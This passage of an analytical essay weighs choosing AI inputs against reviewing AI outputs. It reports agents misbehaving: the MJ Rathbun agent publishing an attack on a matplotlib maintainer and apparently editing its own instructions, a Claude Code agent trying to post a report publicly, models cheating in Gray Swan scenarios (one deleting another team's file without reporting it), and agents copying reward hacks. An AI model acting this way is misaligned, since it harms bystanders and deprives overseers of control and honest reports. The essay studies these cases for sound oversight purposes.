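The human advantage is also narrower than the comparison of 77 with 60 suggests. The 77 per cent figure applies to clear cases that researchers had discussed. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, they agreed with one another's preferences only 53 per cent of the time. An operator who picks a research question alone in a few minutes is in the same position as the researchers before they talked. The figures also measure agreement rather than correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones succeeded.

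*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. The study gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people in the same four fields published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap for presentation and the largest for expected success. The comparison favours people somewhat, because a published paper describes an idea that has already worked well enough to publish. The proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so it is unlikely that the models had simply found good ideas that people had overlooked.

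If this is right, many operators delegate the wrong decision. They choose a broad topic, which models already do fairly well, and leave the machine to choose a concrete approach, where human judgment seems to add more. The AI Scientist's team did better by choosing among about 40 ideas that each came with a plan for the experiments. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of filtering is essential, because research agents that can't recognise an unsound method before they start will only produce flawed work faster. They assembled 1,099 real research proposals to test whether language models can do the filtering.

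A well-chosen plan can still go wrong in execution. The plan behind the accepted workshop paper called for testing the method on two established datasets and then on real translation tasks. The machine instead tested it on synthetic arithmetic, with the overlap that the team later found in the code. The people who selected the plan had approved a better study than the one the machine carried out, and they could learn this only by looking at the result.

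### Invented references and records of checking

Automated systems still get references wrong, though these are among the easiest parts of a paper to check. A language model can cite a paper that does not exist, with a plausible title and authors. To prevent this, the AI Scientist looks up candidate papers in Semantic Scholar, a database of research literature. It searches for up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each paper it cites. Lu and colleagues still list inaccurate citations among its common failures.

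A program can catch an invented paper by looking for it in a database. A real paper that does not support the sentence citing it is harder to catch, because somebody has to read both. Omissions are harder still, because every reference in the paper can be genuine. The accepted workshop paper used a type of neural network called an LSTM but relied on general textbooks instead of citing the 1997 article by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced it. Kosmos gives a source for every statement, which makes checking much faster, but in the experts' sample almost one in five of its statements from the literature was still wrong.

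A reader who can't repeat all this work has to rely on what the researchers disclose. Yamada and colleagues want every AI-generated paper to carry a clear label. Like the notice on the Daily News titles without an editor, such a label warns readers to be careful but doesn't show whether anyone checked the contents. Many people use these tools without checking the output. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) cites an industry report in which 96 per cent of software developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, yet fewer than half consistently verified it. A rule that only required researchers to disclose their use of AI would not distinguish those who checked the output from those who didn't. A more useful rule would require them to state, for each part of the work, who checked the output and what they compared it with.

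Luo and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, under which journals and conferences would demand the complete logs and code for any AI-generated paper and audit them for faults. Reviewers would then have the evidence they now lack, but also much more material to examine. Luo and colleagues also warn that researchers can already pad their CVs by flooding the review system with AI-generated papers. An editor who receives hundreds of these could hardly have a person go through each set of logs.

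Gəruslu and colleagues used an AI system to help review the research on AI-written code, and published a log of their instructions and corrections as an appendix. The system could not open some of the papers, so the researchers supplied the files. When it shortened research questions that it was supposed to copy from each study, they made it restore the original wording. They also had it put back two papers that had disappeared from the analysis for no known reason. Readers can learn from this log which outputs people inspected and what they found, which they could not learn from the choice of topic or a general statement about human oversight. The researchers still missed an inconsistency in the number of studies, which is 24 in the abstract but 22 in the heading of the appendix that lists them.

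## Agents given a task and left to finish it

Kosmos and the AI Scientist take many steps on their own, but the result is a report or paper that a researcher has asked for and expects to read. Agents with access to email, websites and other people's projects can also produce things that nobody asked for. An operator who gives such an agent a task therefore decides much less about the output than one who gives a summariser a transcript.

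When an operator gives a pipeline a transcript to summarise, the transcript supplies most of the facts the summary can contain, and the operator knows to expect one summary. The summary may be wrong, but anyone checking it knows where to find it and what to compare it with. A task describes only a result, so an agent told to keep residents informed about the branch library could email the librarian for a comment, post in a neighbourhood group or file a records request in the operator's name. Each step would serve the task, but the operator would not have chosen any of them, and can't review an email without knowing that the agent wrote one.

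*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic involving its coding agent, Claude Code. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated checker blocked the attempt.

Unrequested actions are also a common complaint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. A language model sorted them into categories, and the largest was "overeagerness", at 43.4 per cent. Nobody verified the reports, and few people post about an agent that did what they wanted, so the collection can't show how often agents do more than they were asked. Most of the incidents did little or no lasting damage.

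### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh described the events in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and later posted a statement by the agent's anonymous operator.

The agent ran on a program called OpenClaw. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as files of instructions for how an agent should behave, a connection to tools such as email and calendars, and a timer. The timer lets the agent act on a schedule without anyone sending it a message.

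According to the statement, the operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software by finding bugs, fixing them and submitting the fixes. The operator told the agent to find projects, answer comments and schedule the work itself. They also told it to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages from it. But the blog was public, and the process had no step for the operator to review posts before they were published.

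The agent's standing instructions were in a file called SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reprints in full. They told the agent that it was "a scientific programming God" and that it should hold strong opinions, support free speech, and not let people or other AI systems "bully or intimidate" it. The only limits were that it should not be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone, and Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary it was.

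The dispute began with a small job that Shambaugh had prepared for beginners. He had found a possible way to make matplotlib slightly faster, measured the gain and written up the solution, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The agent submitted the change. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires a human in the loop for new code and these jobs exist to teach newcomers.

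The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog and linked to it in a comment under the closed submission. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces the opening lines, in which the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". This was close to the truth, but Shambaugh found obvious factual errors elsewhere in the post. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The maintainers later decided the speed gain depended too much on the particular machine, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

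The agent's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, was active at regular intervals for 59 hours. Shambaugh calculated that the attack appeared eight hours into this period. The agent published an apology before the period ended, but the attack stayed online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

In the statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Most of their messages to the agent were a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reaction to its post, they told it to "act more professional". In one line, the operator says they did tell the agent what to say, but that line comes between two denials, and they probably meant "did not".

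### How far to trust the operator's account

Nobody has confirmed the statement. The operator is anonymous, the only public record of the agent's activity is on GitHub, and the operator could have sent it a message at any time during the 59 hours. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He favours the first explanation partly because the research and writing were done so quickly, and partly because the agent's polished style differs from the operator's misspelt prose. Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that a person can easily prompt one to do it.

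The round-the-clock activity is good evidence that software was running, but it would have looked the same if the operator had sent one short message in the eighth hour ordering the attack. If the attack was ordered, the operator was using a new tool to harass someone, and the case has little bearing on whether choosing a task gives a person enough control.

It is also uncertain who wrote the standing instructions in SOUL.md. The file included an invitation for the agent to update it as it learned "who you are" and a request to tell its user about any changes, but it isn't known whether the agent reported any. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion forum, the operator could not say when lines such as "Don't stand down" had entered the file. They suspected that the changes came after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Mistakes in other lines, such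 as "Your a scientific programming God!", suggest a human author.

This uncertainty matters for input control because a person who sets the rules controls them only while they stay as written. RuntimeWire's founder revised his instructions himself, but if Rathbun's agent rewrote its own, the operator was no longer choosing all the inputs and apparently didn't track which ones had changed.

### What better inputs could have prevented

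Fixing bugs in scientific software is a harmless task, so an operator who chose tasks more carefully would probably still have chosen it. Better standing instructions might have helped. A rule against publishing anything about a named person would have covered the attack, but the operator would have had to foresee the need for it. Explicit prohibitions change what agents do, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that telling 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent at best.

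Limiting the agent's access would have been more dependable than instructing it to behave well. If it had been unable to publish on the blog, it could have written the attack but not posted it there. But it could still have made the same accusations in a GitHub comment, because its job required it to comment there. To prevent that, the operator would have had to review its output, holding every public comment until somebody had read it.

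The operator was still somewhat involved. They asked what code the agent had fixed and whether there were new blog posts, and the agent told them about comments on its work. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The operator met one throughout, because they could always stop the agent, and another after the attack, when they had enough information to see why they should. They seem to have lacked a third, a real intention to reduce the risk. Shambaugh suspects that they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

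### How developers oversee coding agents

Rathbun's operator may be unusual. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes what more conscientious users do. It is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, recruited participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and 12 of the 17 also worked there. They let the developers explain in their own words what overseeing an agent meant, then grouped the answers into four kinds of work.

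| Kind of work | When it happens | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Wrote standing instructions; listed files that the agent must never delete |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts the work | Drafted a plan with the agent; split the job into small parts; sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Mostly nothing; some glanced at its log or noticed that it was taking unusually long |
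| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Read the changed code; ran tests; asked for corrections |

The order follows the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely monitored an agent while it was running. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers gave their agents small, quick jobs. One developer had learned to avoid going "completely hands-off" after an agent made conflicting technical decisions in different parts of a project. Smaller jobs left the agent fewer decisions to make and the developer less to review.

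Developers also checked the agent's work more closely when more was at stake. One developer approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

Dhanorkar and colleagues count all four kinds of work as oversight, including writing instructions in advance. Instructions qualify if they respond to a failure the developer has already seen, but writing them to prevent an imagined failure is design. The developers wrote both kinds. One developer described a file of basic instructions that they were "constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating". Dhanorkar and colleagues themselves say they don't want to redefine oversight to include ordinary good engineering.

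Some of the developers also had less control over the inputs than the term suggests. One used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. Another worked with an agent that a different team had set up, and didn't know which model it used.

### Four shortcuts in reviewing an agent's work

Reading everything an agent produces takes time, so the developers found ways to read less. Several assumed the agent would follow its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the work. One read the plan and the final result but said of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between". The interviews can't show how often agents depart from their plans, as the AI Scientist did when it replaced real translation tasks with synthetic arithmetic.

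Another shortcut was to accept code because it passed its tests. One developer argued that with complete tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That may be true, but writing complete tests can be as hard as writing the program. Tests written by the agent are even weaker evidence, because the same misunderstanding can produce both a faulty program and a test that accepts it.

Developers also skimmed, looking at function names, a summary of the changes or a diagram the agent had drawn. Skimming can reveal that a component is missing, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong condition inside one. The agent's own explanations need particular care, since one developer estimated that about a tenth of them were wrong and that these sounded just as confident as the rest.

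The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One developer had published a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Judged only by whether a person had read the code, this was a complete review, but the developer had little basis for rejecting anything.

The researchers did not watch anyone work, so the study describes what developers said they did. The participants were experienced developers at well-funded companies, discussing the agents of mid-2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. The small size of the tasks may be a more important limitation, since agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and a quick check at the end covers far less of such a job.

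### Approvals and interruptions

Usage data from Claude Code cover many more people, though in less depth. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

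Anthropic explains this as a change in strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, also gives a simpler explanation for part of the change. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked.

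The figures fit the idea that people step in selectively, but they don't show that selective intervention works. The count of interruptions leaves out much of what new users do, because refusing an action at a prompt is an intervention but not an interruption. People also interrupt because they have changed their minds or forgotten to mention something. Most importantly, the data don't show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments. Someone who interrupts nine turns in 100 might catch the nine worst mistakes, or might stop nine harmless turns and miss the one that deletes a database.

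Later figures give better evidence that people are selective. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate is partly justified because most single actions are routine, and people can reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach. Even so, users evidently pay more attention when judging a whole plan.

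The approvals offer little protection. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time, and did worse the more requests they had already seen. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of a change to its product.

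Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have let the checker approve actions unless the user has chosen otherwise. The software prompts the user again if the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For most other work, users now look mainly at the plan at the beginning and the result at the end. If they also use the developers' first shortcut and take the plan as a guide to the result, they check only the plan, and their oversight is again limited to choosing inputs.

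### The same 25 scenarios for 20 models

Choosing the task gives a person less control when agents can behave differently on the same task. Test results published in December 2026 in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, show this variation by reporting how often 20 models cheated in the same 25 scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

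Cheating included interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The request was ordinary and the agent did free up the space, so an operator who checked only the amount of free space would have been satisfied.

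The table shows results for seven of the models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
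| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios and had at least 125 runs, so neither the choice of task nor chance can explain the difference between cheating rates of 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. Chance could explain small differences, though. GPT-6.2 Sol, a related OpenAI model, cheated in 1.1 per cent of runs, and a few runs going differently could swap its rank with Astra's.

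The choice of task may still matter. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and a model with a high average may cheat constantly in some and never in others. An operator who knew which scenarios led to cheating could avoid them. Gray Swan also set out to find cheating, so these percentages don't predict how often models cheat in everyday work.

Choosing the model is a form of input control, and in this test it made a large difference, as the choice of browser did for news summaries. An operator who switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra could expect far less cheating on similar tasks without reading any output, but would know this only because Gray Swan had examined what the agents did. Rathbun's operator gave up much of this advantage by switching between models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. Nobody has established which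 model wrote the attack.

An agent's behaviour depends on what it comes across while working, as well as on its task and model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying, but 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's attempt.

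The effect also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record, so they no longer had a cheat to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An operator who looked only at the new problem and its empty record could not have told the two groups apart.

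## Who catches the errors

An operator can choose the task and the model carefully and still not be sure how an agent will behave, so somebody or something has to look for errors afterwards. A person can read every item before release or only a sample, an automated checker can test the drafts, or readers can complain after publication. All of these involve looking at output, which choosing inputs does not. A defender of input control can object that looking achieves little, because people approve most of what a machine shows them. If so, a reviewer's approval provides no protection, and the operator would do better to spend the time on sources and instructions.

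### How much reviewers miss

The objection rests on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Someone with this bias could have the council transcript open and still approve a summary with the wrong verb.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this kind of checking in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82 per cent of the errors that changed a digit, about 77 per cent of those that took a value from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding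 of the reporting rules to spot.

People sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment measures how well people check suggestions, not how much better they would have done without them.

Shaw and Nave did make that comparison in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they set reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In one experiment, with 450 people, immediate feedback and a small payment for correct answers raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent,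 according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. But editors rarely get immediate feedback on a draft, so newsrooms may find this improvement hard to reproduce.

Expertise helps people catch errors, but not always enough. A review called *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of the least experienced fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine tested paid online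 workers who had little reason to care about the answer.

The way a system presents its output also matters. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was seriously wrong in half of them. Some physicians also saw a traffic-light rating of the advice, based on the judgments of three other language models, and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true gain could be from about 1 to 14 points.

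Reviewers therefore miss a large share of errors, and how many they miss depends heavily on the kind of error, the reviewer and the design of the task. This is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof that a text is correct. But even the weakest groups in these experiments rejected some of the wrong answers, so reviewing still catches more than not looking would.

### Why reviewers may get worse with time

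Most experiments last minutes or hours, while an editor may review drafts for years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work itself makes people less able to do it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point about industrial automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. An editor who has written hundreds of council reports knows that a motion to defer leaves the question open. After several years of approving machine-written drafts, the same editor may be slower to notice when a draft presents a deferral as a decision, and a new colleague may never have learned the difference.

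Fatigue adds to the loss of skill. People who approve one harmless request after another stop reading closely, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study of approval requests seem to have done.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approval, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth, confident text that is even easier to approve without thinking. This is a prediction. Much of the evidence for the wider argument comes from related subjects, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help. The claim about lost practice is easier to accept because it matches decades of research on automation.

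Mitchell and colleagues still support review. They propose, among other things, that reviewers record their own view before seeing the machine's, work in shifts and regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also want organisations to plant known errors in the output. If a reviewer misses several, the organisation has direct evidence that the reviewer needs a break or more training. Timing each approval can also reveal declining performance, but they warn that employers could use the records to monitor staff for other purposes.

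### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

Newsrooms give reviewers little time. In *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, Simon warns that tired or rushed journalists may approve a machine's output because it is easier. He adds that requiring a person to check everything conflicts with the main reason for using AI, which is to produce more with less human work.

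On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the agent MJ Rathbun and its attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer. The article attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. Tobitt (2026) reports the explanation of Benj Edwards, one of the article's two named reporters, in *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette. Edwards was ill and rushing when he tried an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from the blog. The tool would not process the post because it described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase in his notes and mistook it for Shambaugh's own words.

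404 Media reports that the site removed the article later that Friday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the editor-in-chief's apology to 15 February, and the site later dismissed Edwards. Accounts differ on who found the error. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* credits the site's editors, but Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that the apology came after Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said those things. An update on Shambaugh's blog supports Futurism's account.

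The case supports the objection less than it first appears to, because it is stronger evidence against reading a draft without comparing it with its sources than against review in general. People wrote the article, two of them signed it, and the site had a strict policy on AI, but the invented quotations were still published. Rereading the draft, however attentively, would probably not have exposed them, because they sounded like something Shambaugh might say. Searching his blog for each quotation would have done so within a minute or two. Such scandals also can't show how often review fails, because an editor who deletes an invented quotation before publication seldom announces it.

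### A hundred items a day

Even poor checking can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. These figures are presumably the share of notes with at least one such error. The remaining errors would still worry patients, but would affect far fewer of them.

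To compare the methods, suppose a pipeline produces 100 items a day and 2 per cent of them are wrong. Suppose also that anyone who reads a wrong item has a 60 per cent chance of catching the error.

| Arrangement | Errors caught a day | Errors that escape a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 2 |
| A person reads all 100 items | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A person reads a random 10 items before release | 0.12 | 1.88 |
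| Two automated checkers each miss 40%, independently of each other | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| Two automated checkers miss the same 40% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A person who reads everything prevents about 440 errors a year. If the reader were as careless as Anthropic's testers and caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, they would still prevent about 100 a year.

The objection is stronger if review makes the operator careless elsewhere, because the reviewer can then catch errors every day without reducing the number that get through. Suppose the operator switches to a cheaper model because a person will be reading the drafts, and errors rise from two a day to five. The reviewer catches three, and two still get through, as many as with the better model and no review.

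Sampling stops few individual errors. At 0.12 catches a day, the first catch takes about eight days on average, and by then some 16 false items have gone out. But the reader spends only a tenth of the time a full-time reader would, and may learn how to prevent later errors. If the first error caught is a misreported postponement, and that fault causes half of all errors, a better instruction could prevent one error a day from then on, nearly as many as a full-time reader would catch.

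A random sample also lets the operator estimate the error rate, which complaints and a good choice of topics cannot do. In 30 days the reader would see 300 items and typically find about four errors. Since the reader catches only 60 per cent of errors, the best estimate is nearly seven errors (four divided by 0.6), a rate of 2.2 per cent. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.7 per cent. The estimate also depends on the share of errors the reader catches, which the operator can measure by planting errors, as in Mitchell and colleagues' test of a reviewer's attention.

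### What automated checkers find

An automated checker doesn't get tired and can read every draft for a few cents, but quality varies widely between checkers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or versions of them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at about 30 cents a paper, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Another commercial tool cost about 50 dollars a paper and caught 57.

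*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found an even wider range. Skepthical, one of the strongest systems, detected about 70 per cent of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, while two freely available models built to review machine-learning papers detected at most 2.3 per cent. Even on machine-learning papers, those two detected only 1.7 and 2.8 per cent. An operator who installed one of them could truthfully say that software checks every draft, but almost every error would still get through. As with language models, an operator can choose a checker well only if somebody has tested the candidates.

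Checkers also raise false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured them for a checker of published papers about AI. Researchers examined all 316 mistakes the checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. In a separate test, the checker found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes, the same rate as the imaginary reader above.

Omissions are the main weakness. Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. For example, he had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

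Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this weakness in notes of medical consultations. They gave checkers the transcript with either a complete note or a version that contained one error, then compared the scores. A checker that guessed would score the faulty note lower half the time. Across eight designs, the checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of cases when content was added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when something was missing. Neither rewording the question nor taking several votes helped much.

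It did help to have the software first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. For the council service, the list might include the vote, the motion and the date when the library returns to the agenda. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. At that rate, the software would still miss most omissions. Physicians in another study cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a human reader may be most useful for catching omissions.

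Opinions from a large trial support the same conclusion. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people involved in reviewing for AAAI, a major AI conference that added AI reviews to the human ones. Among reviewers and organisers, 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

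### When two models make the same mistake

A second checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two checkers accept the same false statement. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, the chance that both miss a given error is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

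The first part is the chance that both checkers miss an error if their misses are independent. The second part adds the effect of the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 when two equally accurate checkers miss exactly the same errors. When each misses 40 per cent of errors, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.24ρ. At two errors a day, this gives the table's figures of 0.32 when ρ is 0 and 0.8 when ρ is 1.

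Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims from five datasets and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. At that value, 0.44 errors would get through each day in the example. The second checker would catch almost half of the errors that got past the first, but fewer than an operator would expect if they assumed the two checkers' errors were independent.

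Using models from different companies helps only a little. The researchers also tried to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the example, that difference would prevent about one error every three weeks. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 per cent instead of 9.8, and with another method it was slightly higher. More accurate checkers would help more. If each missed 30 per cent of errors instead of 40, and the correlation stayed at 0.25, the number that both miss would fall from 0.44 to 0.29 a day.

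These measurements concern two models that judge the same claims. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more closely related when one model writes a summary and another checks it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.391. A panel of n judges with average error correlation ρ is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which gives 2.18 for these nine. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), while nine independent judges would be expected to fail together on less than one.

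This affects majority votes most. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

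This also explains why Litvak got such good results from combining systems whose misses only partly overlapped. He counted an error as found if any system reported it, so the others could not outvote one good checker. This rule also produces more false alarms. Suppose the two independent checkers in the example each flag 5 per cent of the sound drafts, and the operator holds back every draft that either of them flags. A person would then have to read about 11 drafts a day instead of 100. Nine or ten of those 11 would be sound, but they would include nearly 1.7 of the two daily errors, or about 1.6 with a correlation of 0.25. The reader would still have to compare each draft with its source, because someone who sees mostly false alarms will be tempted to approve the rest without checking.

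Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. An operator could ask each checker separately whether the transcript supports "the council voted to close the library" and whether it supports "the council did not vote to close the library". A checker that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and if two checkers do so, they share an error. In the researchers' tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models agreed to accept were false, and this method could prove that at least 11 per cent were. It can't detect a shared error when both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one.

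### Publishing no more than people can check

Human review has a limit that better software does not remove. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses it as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Beyond that point, reviewers have to skip items or rush. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the time they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

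If the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage, hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem. With capacity fixed, the time until the work exceeds it is ln(s) / ln(1 + g), where s is the ratio of capacity to current workload and g is the yearly growth. An organisation with twice the capacity it needs and a workload growing by 30 per cent a year would run out of capacity in 2.6 years. A cap on the number of items removes one source of growth. Naito's argument is theoretical, and its simulations use assumed figures.

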